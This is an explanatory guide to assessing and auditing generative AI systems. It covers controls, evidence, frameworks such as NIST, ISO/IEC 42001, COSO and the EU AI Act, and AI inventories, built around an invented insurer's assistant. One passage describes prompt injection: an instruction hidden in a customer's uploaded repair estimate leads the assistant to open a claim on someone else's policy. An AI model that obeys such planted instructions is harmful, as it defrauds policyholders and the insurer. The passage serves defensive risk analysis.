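# Assessing and auditing the risks of generative AI systems in organisations

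## What is assessed and what an audit is

Generative AI auditing means checking whether an organisation has its generative AI systems under control, based on evidence and stated criteria. It builds on risk assessment, which means identifying what could go wrong with a system and estimating how likely and how severe each failure would be. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code. Much of it runs on large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The organisation that uses such a system is the deployer. The provider, which built the model, is usually a different company, and the deployer often cannot see how the model works or when it changes.

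What an auditor examines is seldom the model alone. It is the generative AI workload: the deployed application together with all it runs on.

### The parts of a workload

A hypothetical insurer has an assistant that answers policyholders' questions using 20,000 policy documents. The assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, and it can open a claim but not pay one.

A customer writes that a pipe has burst and asks whether the policy covers the floor. The application searches the document store and picks out a few passages that look relevant, a step known as retrieval. It combines them with the customer's question and the system prompt, standing instructions that the insurer wrote and the customer never sees. The model receives all of this and writes an answer. If the customer wants to make a claim, the model sends a request to a tool, here the claims software, which opens a file. Access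 rights limit what the search can return and what the tool can do, and the logs record each step. A failure can start in any of these parts.

| Part | A failure that can start there (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model | It states that the policy covers flood damage, though no document supports this. Such a fluent but false or unsupported statement is a hallucination. |
| System prompt | An employee shortens the instructions to make replies friendlier and deletes the line that sends injury claims to a person. |
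| Document store | Last year's policy wording stays in the store, and the assistant quotes it accurately. |
| Tools | The claims software is slow to respond, the assistant sends its request again, and the customer has two claims. |
| Access rights | The search runs with an employee's permissions, and a reply to one customer contains another customer's claim history. |
| Logs | The application saves its answers but not the passages behind them, so nobody can work out why a customer got a wrong one. |

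A better model would fix the hallucination but not the outdated wording. This is why guidance on internal control now covers parts of the system that engineers used to edit freely. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), from a committee sponsored by five American accounting and auditing associations, treats prompts and connections to document stores like other controlled system settings, with a version history, an approval process and a way to roll back changes. For uses with significant impact, it also calls for records detailed enough for an investigation, such as prompts, outputs, system messages, model version, parameters and plugins.

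### Why a good model does not make a safe application

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's infocomm and media regulator, ran a pilot in 2025 that matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot's premise was that work on model safety is necessary but not sufficient. One reason is context, since a hospital can tolerate far less hallucination than an internal helpdesk. The other is complexity, because every data source or business system that a deployer connects to the model adds a place where something can break.

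*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) supports the premise experimentally. It put harmful questions to five small open models under four conditions: with no documents, with Wikipedia articles that included the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked it, and with random harmless articles. All five models produced the most unsafe answers when the documents contained the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B ranked third safest without documents and last with them. Random articles gave the safest results, so the extra text alone does not explain the change. *RAG-Safety-Bench* tested no commercial models, and its rates may not apply to the kind an insurer would rent. Even so, a safety score for a bare model may not hold once somebody connects the model to documents.

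The choice of model still matters. An earlier study, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), found that many of a model's unsafe answers persisted with retrieval and that new ones appeared. It concluded that the safest model without retrieval will probably also be the safest with it.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also points out that retrieved documents may make a system's answers more accurate but carry hostile instructions into it. If the insurer's assistant also read repair estimates that customers upload, a fraudster could hide an instruction in one to open a claim under somebody else's policy. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Whether it succeeds depends on the access rights and the claims software as well as on the model.

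### Why auditing it is harder than auditing ordinary software

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing companies' controls over financial reporting, treats an automated control as generally less risky than one that depends on a person, provided the surrounding IT controls work. A payroll program that calculated tax correctly in March will do the same in April unless somebody changes it. Generative AI weakens this expectation of consistency in three ways.

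A generative AI system can give different answers to the same question. The model assigns probabilities to possible next fragments of text, and the software normally picks one partly at random. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero removes this randomness, but answers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic, so one customer's answer can depend on how busy the server was. An organisation that controls its own serving software can prevent this, though doing so makes the system somewhat slower, but a deployer that rents a model over the internet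 has to rely on the provider to do it.

Larger differences arise when the model decides what to search for. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) asked a deployed assistant for product documentation 739 questions, ten times each, with the settings fixed. The assistant found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but all ten times for only 50.9%. The most common point of divergence between two runs was the number of searches the assistant launched in its first round. In 185 pairs of answers, the search steps matched but the facts contradicted each other. When asked what a development sandbox is, the assistant wrote in one run that production sandboxes cannot be reset and in another that they can, with caution. The study covers only one system, and finding the right page is only a proxy for giving a right answer, but the gap is wide enough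 to make a test that asks each question once unreliable.

If 500 customers a day ask the insurer's assistant the same question and it gets the answer wrong one time in 50, about ten customers a day receive a wrong answer. A tester who asks once has a 98% chance of getting a correct answer and missing the problem. Conventional software tests, which compare actual output with expected output, also become unreliable; *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) calls them "flaky by design". COSO expects organisations to rely less on a single pass or fail and more on tolerance ranges for several qualities at once, such as accuracy and data leakage.

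A system's behaviour can also change after approval without new code, because of new documents, prompts, model versions or users. This is called drift. Providers sometimes alter the systems behind a commercial model without announcing it, and *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns researchers that outputs shift over time as a result. OpenAI supplies a "fingerprint" that lets users detect a change of configuration but not restore the earlier one. Drift can also start in the data. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a marketing team's source stops updating after a supplier changes its interface, and the system goes on producing summaries that omit a major competitor's new product. An auditor who reviewed only code changes would miss this problem because the application's code has not changed.

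A correct answer is also harder to define for a generative system than for a tax calculation, which has one right result. An answer about a burst pipe can be accurate but leave out the excess, or be complete but hard to follow. Gupta and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,454 pairs of answers that differed even though the search steps matched. It classed 840 as differences in completeness and 185 as contradictions, and could not place the remaining 429 clearly in either group. They also compared two versions of the assistant. The version that planned its own searches scored 97.0% for comprehensiveness, against 74.4% for a simpler version that searched only once, but the retrieved documents supported only 82.9% of its claims, against 95.7% for the simpler version. Which is better depends on what the deployer needs, and an insurer would probably give more weight to supported claims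 than to comprehensiveness. Somebody has to make that choice and write it down before an auditor can measure the system against it.

### Assessment, testing, monitoring, audit and attestation

People often use these words loosely. They differ in who does the work, when, and what comes out of it.

| Activity | Who does it | When | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The team responsible for the system, with risk specialists | Before launch, and again after significant changes | A rated list of possible failures |
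| Testing | Engineers or a specialist firm | Before launch, and again after changes | Measurements of how the system behaves on chosen inputs |
| Monitoring | The team that runs the system, with risk and compliance staff | Throughout use | Trends, alerts and records of incidents |
| Audit | Someone other than those responsible for the system | At intervals, covering a stated period or date | Findings against stated criteria, with evidence |
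| Attestation | An outside auditor | At the end of an engagement | A signed opinion that stated controls exist or worked |

Testing and auditing are the activities most often confused. The Singapore pilot required a tester from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application, and it deliberately left out process compliance. The insurer could hire such a tester and learn that its assistant misquotes the excess in 2% of replies. An auditor would also ask whether the insurer had set a limit for such errors, who accepted the result, and what happened next.

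Monitoring does not replace the other activities either. COSO notes that day-to-day monitoring can miss a gradual loss of accuracy, and it recommends separate evaluations that use historical or hypothetical data and simulated attacks.

An attestation carries the most formal weight, but readers can easily overestimate what it guarantees. US rules for financial reporting, set out in PCAOB's *AS 2201 ARM Amendment*, require the auditor's report to state that the standards call for "reasonable assurance", which is a high standard but not certainty. The opinion covers the company's controls over its financial reporting as a whole. If the client restricts the scope of the work, the auditor must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. By analogy, a clean opinion on the insurer's controls would not mean that every answer its assistant gave was right.

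### Controls and the evidence for them

A control is a rule, setting, test or human check meant to prevent or detect a failure. For example, suppose the invented insurer requires a claims handler to approve every claim the assistant opens before the claim moves on to payment.

The PCAOB distinguishes between a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness is whether the control would do its job if competent people with the necessary authority followed it. Operating effectiveness is whether it ran as designed, with such people performing it. The insurer's rule passes on design, because a trained handler who reads the conversation and the policy should catch most claims that the assistant opened in error. But in the logs for April to June, the auditor finds that thousands of claims went on to payment and none has a recorded approval, so the rule fails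 on operating effectiveness.

A control can also be carried out every time and still not work. Suppose handlers approve every claim, but their screen shows only the assistant's summary of it. The log will record every approval, but the control cannot catch a wrong summary. COSO makes a related distinction for financial reporting. A manager who approves a match between records using only the AI's output is relying on the AI, so the organisation needs stronger evidence, including the documented prompt, configuration and model version. A manager who redoes the match on all items or a sample is not relying on the AI in that sense.

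Audit evidence is the records that support a finding, such as settings, logs, test results and signed approvals. *AS 2201* ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence each ordinarily produces. The weakest is inquiry, such as asking the claims manager whether handlers approve claims, and it is never enough on its own to conclude that a control is effective. Next is observation, where the auditor watches a handler at work, though people tend to follow rules while an auditor is watching. Inspection, which ranks third, means reading the approval records. The strongest is re-performance, where the auditor repeats the approval check on a sample of claims, using the original conversation and policy.

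The approvals may be missing only because the software failed to record them. The auditor can look for other evidence of approval, such as emails or entries in the claims system, but without it cannot conclude that the control worked. A single missing approval would not necessarily mean that the control was ineffective, because the standard accepts that an effective control can have some deviations. The auditor has to judge how many missing approvals are too many, and needs more evidence for that judgement when the control is riskier.

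### The three lines model and independence

Large organisations commonly divide this work using the three lines model. The UK's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence", according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a history by a risk software vendor. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, popularised the idea in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. The current version, listed among the IIA's *Statements of Position*, dates from July 8, 2026 and keeps the core structure.

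The first line is management, which owns the risks and designs and operates the controls. At the insurer, this means the team that runs the assistant and the handlers who approve claims. The second line is risk and compliance staff, who support the first line with their expertise and monitor and challenge its work. They might ask why the assistant can open injury claims. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance on whether the whole arrangement works. It can advise management but does not make management decisions.

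The borders between the lines are less clear in practice. Norman Marks, a writer on governance and risk, objects that the 2026 definition of the second line is now so wide that it could include information security, finance and even production supervisors. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, he doubts that the model still changes any decision a board would make. His objection also applies to AI. A security engineer at the insurer who sets the assistant's access rights, and then advises on whether they are tight enough, works in both lines. Whichever line the engineer is assigned to, someone else should also check those rights.

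Auditors need independence because people judge their own work kindly and find it hard to report on their superiors. If the insurer's auditor answered to the claims director, the finding about missing approvals would go first to the person it embarrasses. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that reporting to the board lets internal audit raise problems without undue influence. An auditor who had helped to write the approval rule would be judging their own work, and the IIA calls for safeguards whenever the head of internal audit takes on second-line duties. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (IIA, 2026) stresses that independence does not mean complete isolation, and an auditor who never spoke to the team running the assistant would struggle to understand its logs.

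## Choosing the standard to judge a system against

An auditor compares a system with stated criteria, so somebody has to choose the criteria first. Most well-known documents on AI contain process standards, which set out how an organisation should manage its systems. Behaviour criteria set out what a particular system must do and how reliably, such as quoting the right excess in 99 replies out of 100. The invented insurer needs both kinds and will have to write most of the behaviour criteria itself.

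The EU's AI Act is law, while the frameworks from NIST, ISO, COSO and the Cloud Security Alliance are voluntary unless a contract requires them.

### NIST's framework and its generative AI profile

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies, roles and accountability, and supports the other three. *Map* means describing a system's purpose, users and setting, and working out what could go wrong. *Measure* means testing and tracking those risks. *Manage* means ranking the risks, deciding what to do about each one and responding to incidents.

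Each function breaks down into outcomes that an organisation can show evidence for. One outcome under *measure* is that the system performs acceptably in conditions similar to those it is used in. The insurer could support this with test results on real policyholders' questions, whereas a model's score on a public benchmark would be weak evidence. The framework has no pass mark, because NIST leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance for risk.

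A companion document from July 2024, the generative AI profile, applies the framework to twelve risks and suggests more than 200 actions. The risks include confabulation (NIST's word for hallucination), data privacy, information security and dependence on other companies' components. Some, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons, hardly concern an insurer's assistant. The profile works best as a checklist, with the insurer going through all twelve risks and recording why it set some aside.

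### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42005

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, contains requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation directs its AI work. The organisation defines the system's scope, adopts an AI policy, assesses risks and impacts, and chooses controls. It then carries out internal audits, has management review the results, and corrects any problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to write a statement of applicability that justifies including or leaving out each one.

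The evidence is mainly records, such as the policy, risk assessments, audit reports and minutes of management reviews. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard, which isn't possible with NIST's framework. Anyone reading a certificate should check its scope first, because the insurer could have its underwriting department certified and leave the assistant out.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on one task within this system, assessing how an AI system may affect people and society. Organisations cannot be certified against it. The guidance covers what to document, including intended uses, foreseeable misuse, the people affected, and likely benefits and harms. If the insurer's assistant wrongly tells a customer that the policy excludes a burst pipe, an ordinary business risk assessment could rate the error as minor because the insurer may lose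 nothing. An impact assessment would include the harm to the customer, whose floor goes unrepaired.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025 with 243 control objectives in 18 domains, including access management, data security and model security. The matrix also assigns responsibility for controls among the companies involved, such as the cloud host, the model provider and the builder of the application. A deployer that rents its model can use this to find controls that each company assumes another is operating. The catalogue is strongest on security, and would help the insurer decide who may change the assistant's access rights, but not how complete an answer about flood cover has to be.

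### COSO's guidance on internal control

COSO issued guidance in February 2026 for both auditors and managers. It adapts COSO's 2013 internal control framework, which most US listed companies already use to report on their controls over financial reporting. The framework has five components, divided into 17 principles.

| Component | Part of what COSO expects for generative AI | Evidence at the insurer (invented) |
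|---|---|---|
| Control environment | A named owner for each tool, an acceptable use policy and training suited to each role | The claims director's appointment as owner, and training records |
| Risk assessment | Clear objectives and success criteria, and a risk register that changes when the system does | A register entry dated the same week as a new model version |
| Control activities | Human review in proportion to risk, and separation of those who configure the AI from those who approve its outputs | Access lists showing that prompt writers cannot approve claims |
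| Information and communication | Records of prompts, sources and versions, and notice of changes to those affected | A message telling handlers that the policy wording has changed |
| Monitoring | Continuous indicators, separate evaluations, and follow-up of deficiencies | A log of faults with causes, deadlines and the owner's signature |

Under risk assessment, COSO also expects an organisation to ask whether it needs generative AI. Ordinary rule-based software can be more reliable and less risky. For example, the insurer's assistant could look up the excess in a database and insert it into the reply, so the model doesn't have to generate the number.

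COSO classifies systems by what they do, since product names change quickly. Its eight capability types are data extraction, data transformation, transaction processing, workflow orchestration, judgement and forecasting, monitoring, knowledge retrieval, and collaboration with people through chat. One application can belong to several types. The insurer's assistant belongs to three because it retrieves knowledge, chats with people and can open a claim, which is a step in a workflow.

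Each type has its own weak points. For retrieval, COSO asks organisations to check whether the documents fully cover the subject before anyone relies on the answers. For workflows, it recommends simulating routing changes before they go live and recording the expected route so that deviations are visible. COSO gives automatic processing of insurance claims as an example of transaction processing. If the insurer later allowed its assistant to pay claims, it would have to add the controls for that type.

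COSO's five approaches to showing that an AI control works are human review, performance testing, comparison of several models, statistical monitoring of outputs, and validation by a third party. In one of its examples, an agent that reconciles accounts posts an entry automatically only if its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and a sample is checked afterwards. This rule comes close to a behaviour criterion, but the company still has to choose the threshold and validate it, because a confidence score is useful only if high scores go with correct matches.

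### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk: banned practices, high-risk uses, limited-risk uses, and everything else. A system can be high-risk on product safety grounds, for example as a safety component in a machine that needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications or scoring people's credit.

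Annex III's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It would therefore cover an assistant that helped to set life insurance premiums, but probably not one that answers questions about home policies and opens claims. An exception applies to listed uses that pose no significant risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. It never covers systems that profile people. A provider that relies on the exception has to document its reasoning and register the system.

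Article 8 requires high-risk systems to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The duties below come from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the amended text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The examples of evidence in the third column are not part of the law.

| Article | Duty | Evidence an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life until the remaining risk is acceptable, and test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | A risk file, and thresholds dated before the tests |
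| 10, data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine it for harmful bias | Records of where data came from and what the examination found |
| 11, documentation | Write technical documentation before launch and keep it current | A version history that matches the system in use |
| 12, records | Build the system so that it logs relevant events automatically | The logs for a chosen day |
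| 13, information | Give deployers clear instructions, including accuracy levels and known limitations | The instructions, compared with test results |
| 14, human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | A demonstration that the stop function works |
| 15, accuracy and security | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Declared accuracy figures and simulated attacks |

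Engineers can turn parts of these articles, such as the logging duty, into automatic tests. Article 15 is harder to test because it sets no number for what is "appropriate". Harmonised European standards should eventually supply more detail, and a system that conforms to them is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026 and covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. Because this is a process standard and the others were still in development, an auditor who wants to know how accurate a high-risk system must be still has to look at the provider's own thresholds.

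### Who counts as provider and who as deployer

The Act gives most duties for high-risk systems to the provider. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The insurer rents its model, so in everyday terms the insurer is a deployer. But if it built the assistant around that model and runs the assistant under its own brand, it is probably also the assistant's provider under the Act.

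Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and monitor the system. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities. A financial institution can fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial services law, so an auditor at an insurer would look for evidence in the insurer's existing governance records as well as in its AI files.

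Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the insurer's staff started using a general-purpose chatbot to price health cover, the insurer could take on the provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to supply documentation, known limitations and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The insurer would then have no right to the information it needs to fulfil its duties, so the audit file should include the original provider's terms of use.

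### Disclosure and marking under Article 50

Transparency duties apply to many systems that are not high-risk. Article 50 contains four, which DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, divides equally between providers and deployers:

- Providers of systems that interact with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect its origin.
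- Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features must inform the people exposed to them.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility.

If the insurer is the assistant's provider, the first duty applies to it, and the second probably does too. The second duty exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input, but an assistant that composes new answers is unlikely to qualify. An auditor can check the first duty by opening the chat window. For the second, the auditor could run the detection tool on a sample of replies, since a policy stating that the insurer marks its outputs would show only its intention to do so.

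Article 50 requires marking to be effective and robust only as far as this is technically feasible, which leaves room for dispute about short pieces of text. A code of practice came out on June 10, 2026, and the Commission published separate guidelines on July 20. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally calls for providers to use several layers of marking. Neither document is binding, and DLA Piper notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively. Following the code does not create a presumption of compliance. Breaching Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

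### The dates now in force

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending regulation of July 8, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone Article 50 as a whole. The regulation entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Many papers on the AI Act still give the old start date for the high-risk rules, August 2, 2026.

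| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Most bans on prohibited practices, and the duty concerning staff's AI literacy |
| August 2, 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including Article 50, and the main enforcement powers |
| December 2, 2026 | Marking by generative systems that were on the market before August 2, 2026, and new bans on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
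| December 2, 2027 | Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26 for the uses listed in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | The same articles for AI in regulated products |

The grace period for marking has therefore ended, so generative systems launched before August 2026 now have to meet the same marking duty as newer ones. The Omnibus also softened the literacy duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now have to take measures to support its development. Records of suitable training would be natural evidence of these measures.

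High-risk systems already in use before the new start dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. This exemption could be hard to apply to generative AI, because a supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year. An organisation that expects to rely on it should keep dated records of its model versions, prompts and tools, because otherwise it cannot show that the design stayed the same.

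### The gap in US bank guidance

American bank regulators, by contrast, exclude generative and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) from their guidance on model risk because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". Three agencies issued the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, on April 17, 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, which had guided banks on managing the risks of their models since 2011. SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and covers complex methods that turn input data into quantitative estimates, such as a forecast of loan losses. The exclusion appears in a footnote, and other AI models remain in scope.

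A bank could read the footnote as permission to scrutinise a chatbot less than a credit model. SR 26-2 is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. Some of its methods would also suit a chatbot poorly. Outcomes analysis, for example, compares a model's estimates with what later happened, but a written explanation of mortgage terms often has no later outcome to compare with.

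The other reading is that the bank has to fill the gap itself. The same footnote states that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls for any tool outside the guidance. Supervisors can still act against violations of law, or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. This reading fits the text better, since the agencies gave novelty as their reason and did not suggest the risk was low.

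Without an outside criterion, auditors can check a bank's generative system only against the bank's own policy, and a vague policy is easy to satisfy. A bank can reduce this problem by voluntarily adopting the parts of SR 26-2 that carry over well to generative systems. These include keeping a complete inventory of models, validating suppliers' products even if the code is secret, and "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get things changed.

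Some systems combine generative and conventional models. For example, a bank might use a generative model to summarise loan applicants' documents and feed the summaries into a conventional credit model. The guidance still covers the credit model, and it treats the quality of inputs as part of a model's risk, so the bank would have good reason to test the summaries too.

### How a company can pass on process and fail on behaviour

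Suppose the insurer obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers the assistant. The insurer has an AI policy, an owner for the assistant and a risk register that lists wrong statements about the excess. The standard requires the insurer to decide what to monitor and how. The insurer decides that an employee will check 50 replies about the excess each month, and the employee always does.

Suppose the assistant gets the excess wrong in 2% of such replies. The chance that all 50 checked replies are correct is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the check finds nothing in roughly one month out of three. In the other months it usually finds one or two errors, which the employee corrects and records. If 1,000 of the 10,000 daily conversations mention the excess, about 20 customers a day still receive a wrong figure, even though the insurer has followed its procedure and kept complete records.

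A capable auditor might object that the sample is too small or that nobody looked for the cause of repeated errors. Management standards require organisations to evaluate their monitoring and correct problems, so a good process should eventually expose bad behaviour. But the auditor cannot call 2% a failure until somebody has set a limit. Conversely, a small team may run an accurate assistant with no written policy. Its test results would be good, but the team would have little evidence that they will stay good after the next change.

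### A choice for the insurer

If the insurer sells home insurance in the EU, it should start with the law. It has to comply with Article 50 now. It should also record why the assistant falls outside Annex III and revisit that conclusion whenever the assistant gains a new function.

COSO's guidance is the best process standard for the insurer because the assistant's main risks come from a few specific functions, and COSO links controls and evidence to such functions. The insurer can use NIST's twelve risks to check for omissions, ISO/IEC 42005 to assess effects on policyholders, and the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue to divide security duties with its suppliers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can wait unless a business partner asks for one. An insurer that sold its assistant to other insurers might reasonably put certification first, because its customers would want assurance that they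 could compare across suppliers.

None of these documents contains the limits for the assistant's behaviour, so the insurer writes its own. The figures here are invented.

| Behaviour | Limit |
|---|---|
| The reply states the excess correctly | At least 99.5% of replies that mention it |
| The policy wording in force supports what the reply states about cover | At least 98% of such statements |
| The assistant passes a reported injury to a person | Every case |
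| The reply reveals another customer's data | No case, and any breach stops the service |
| The assistant opens a duplicate or mistaken claim | At most 1 in 200 claims opened |

The claims director signs these limits, and the risk department challenges them before anyone runs the tests. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires limits to be set before testing. This is sensible for other systems too, because a team that already knows its assistant is right 97% of the time will be tempted to decide that 97% is enough.

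## Listing AI systems and rating their risks

The insurer can set limits only for the AI systems it knows about. It runs the assistant, but its staff may also be summarising medical reports with a free chatbot, and its accounting software may have gained an AI feature in last month's update. Risk assessment therefore starts with an inventory, a list of every AI system in use. The organisation then describes each use, identifies what could go wrong, rates those failures and assigns the use a tier, which determines how much testing and review it gets.

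### What self-reporting misses

The simplest way to build an inventory is to ask each department what it uses, as New York City does. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, has examined the city's AI governance twice. The first audit, published in 2023, covered a sample of agencies, including the police and the education department, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". The Comptroller published a follow-up on August 27, 2026. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city's technology office had only partially implemented all three of the first audit's recommendations, which were to adopt a unified AI framework, identify gaps in policy, and introduce policies to fill them.

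As of April 2026, New York City still had no complete inventory of its AI tools. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* describes the auditors' recurring concern that agencies report their own tools and that some risk assessments are voluntary. The auditors credited the city with a steering committee and preliminary guidance on generative AI. But the technology office had not finished its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, and there was still no agreement on what counts as AI.

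The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) reports 86 tools at 19 agencies for 2025, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022. The increase could come from wider use, better reporting or both. The law that requires the report covers only tools that make or support decisions affecting the public, so a chatbot that drafts internal memos could stay off the list even if every agency reported honestly.

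New York State's own inventory has similar gaps. Only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies reported any AI, and they listed 19 programs. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, used contract records and public announcements to identify systems missing from the inventory. The motor vehicles department listed two tools but left out the facial recognition it has used since 2010. Two agencies had contracts for the same threat-monitoring service, but only one listed it. Some omissions may have been legitimate, because the state left out purely internal tools and let agencies request secrecy for safety or privacy reasons. However, nobody had independently checked the entries, so readers could not tell legitimate omissions from oversights.

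Even an organisation with a register may leave AI systems out of it. Auditors in the Australian state of New South Wales examined AI in ten government agencies, all of which had a register. Yet IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed. Only one had considered AI in its procurement documents and contracts. The insurer could have a similar gap if a repair contractor used AI to estimate damage. The insurer's departments could truthfully say that they do not use such a tool, although its output affects what policyholders receive.

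A questionnaire works better if it avoids the term "AI" where possible. "Does any software you use write text, summarise documents or suggest decisions?" is easier to answer than a question based on a legal definition. A second question can cover suppliers.

### Finding unapproved use

Even a good questionnaire will miss tools that staff would rather not mention. *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations* (Joshi, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) defines shadow AI as the use of unauthorised AI models outside the organisation's oversight, and warns that it can lead to data leaks and reliance on bad outputs. An organisation can look for shadow AI in records it already keeps for other purposes.

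| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Company devices that contact known AI services, how often, and how much data they send | Personal phones, and AI features inside approved software |
| Expense and purchasing records | Subscriptions on company cards, and contracts with AI suppliers | Free accounts, and features that a supplier adds to an existing contract |
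| Permissions granted to outside apps | Apps that staff have allowed to read company email, calendars or files | Text that staff paste into a chatbot without linking an account |

The third record is the list of permissions that employees have given to apps. For example, when an employee signs up for a tool that takes meeting notes, the tool may ask for access to the company calendar. If the employee clicks "allow", the company's email or calendar service stores this permission. An administrator can list these permissions, see what each app may read, and withdraw them. Apps can keep their access long after employees have stopped using them, so the list is worth checking even where staff have few AI subscriptions.

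None of these records shows why somebody used a tool. Suppose the insurer's network logs show that 40 claims handlers visit the same chatbot every day, while expense records contain only two subscriptions. The logs look the same whether a handler is polishing an email or pasting in a customer's medical report. The insurer has to ask the handlers, who will answer more openly if it promises not to punish past use and offers an approved alternative. In many countries, it also has to tell staff about this kind of monitoring.

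### Describing each use

An entry that reads "customer chatbot, approved" doesn't contain enough detail to support a risk assessment. *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space* (van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom, 2026), a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), lists what an organisation should record for every tool. The insurer's entry for its assistant could look like this.

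| Item in the MIT CISR list | The insurer's entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Foundation model | A rented commercial model, with its version number |
| System prompt | Written by the digital team, last changed on October 3 |
| Connected data, and whether anyone has verified access rights | 20,000 policy documents, verified; claim histories, not yet verified |
| Permitted users | Policyholders who have logged in |
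| Authorised contexts | Questions about cover, and opening claims |
| Required human review | A handler approves each claim before it moves on to payment |
| Accountable person | The claims director |
| Permissions of agents | Can open a claim, cannot pay one |

Each entry should describe a single use, since one product can have several. If handlers also use the assistant to draft letters refusing claims, that use needs its own entry, because a mistake in those letters has different consequences. COSO's capability types can help to separate uses. The most valuable item in this table is probably "not yet verified", because the insurer can fix that before rating any risk.

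### Identifying what could go wrong

The MIT CISR briefing draws on 62 interviews with data and technology executives to map where risks arise. Any use of generative AI has six components: training data, the foundation model, the user's prompt, the system prompt, the output, and what a person does with the output. Using document stores or agents adds more components. The briefing gives the example of a hiring manager who asks a model for a job description. The model may have learned outdated hiring practices from its training data, and its polished draft makes invented requirements hard to spot. If the manager posts the draft without reading it, good candidates may not apply.

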